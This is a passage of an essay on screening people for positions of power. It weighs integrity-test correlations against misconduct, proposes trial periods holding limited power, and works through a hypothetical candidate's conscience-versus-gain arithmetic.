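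For selectors, the choice between 0.15 and 0.42 matters a great deal. Suppose they give such a test to the 800 sincere candidates and hire the ten highest scorers. If loyalty and test scores follow bell curves with a given correlation, the results are roughly these:

| Correlation between score and loyalty | Chance that each of the ten is loyal | Chance that all ten are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 0.4% |
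| 0.11 | 68% | 2% |
| 0.15 | 72% | 4% |
| 0.42 | 92% | a little over 40% |

The figure of 0.42 is probably too high, because the same people filled in both the test and the report of their misconduct, and someone frank in one is likely to be frank in the other. The figure of 0.15 may be too low, because employers never find out about much of their staff's misconduct. With a perfect lie detector, researchers could settle the question by giving workers an integrity test and asking them a few years later what they had stolen. Using the detector to find out which other tests work might do more good than using it on candidates.

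Neither figure measures loyalty, though. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, a technical report on the older review, found that the tests predict disruptive behaviour in general better than they predict theft alone, and withholding one file is a much narrower act than theft. Test scores also stop being informative if power changes everyone regardless of their honesty scores, as it changed the leaders in the Swiss experiment.

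### A little power first

None of the evidence so far shows what a candidate does with power. Selectors could find out by having her run a laboratory's budget for a year or hold a post that ends on a fixed date, then watching whether she spends the money as she promised or leaves on time. Afterwards they could question her and the people who worked under her.

The trial should contain the same kinds of temptation as the real job. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, reviewed decades of experiments and sorted the situations into four broad kinds. A person may be able to exploit someone, to repay good or bad treatment, to choose between a gain now and a larger one later, or to depend on others without knowing what they will do. A budget mostly tests whether Ruth will exploit someone. In the job, she will also feel let down by the board and unsure what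 the government will do, so the trial should include an overseer who makes a decision she thinks is foolish.

By the earlier rule of thumb, people break a promise when the gain exceeds their conscience plus the penalty they expect. Ruth's conscience is 5, and she will need a conscience of 19 to keep her promise once she is indispensable. A trial that offered her a gain of 8 with an expected penalty of 1 would expose her, since 5 plus 1 is less than 8. A colleague with a conscience of 10 would pass the same trial and still break his promise six years later by keeping the file. To catch him, the selectors would have to offer a gain of more than 11. To be sure of anyone, they would have to offer the full 20 that Ruth could gain by keeping the file, a temptation as great as the one they fear.

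The trial also fails if Ruth thinks the selectors are watching, because the penalty she expects then goes back up to 10 and she behaves perfectly. Selectors may therefore learn more from how candidates used power they held before hearing of the project. Ruth's former students and assistants would know how she treated people who couldn't complain, when she had no reason to think anyone would ever ask them.
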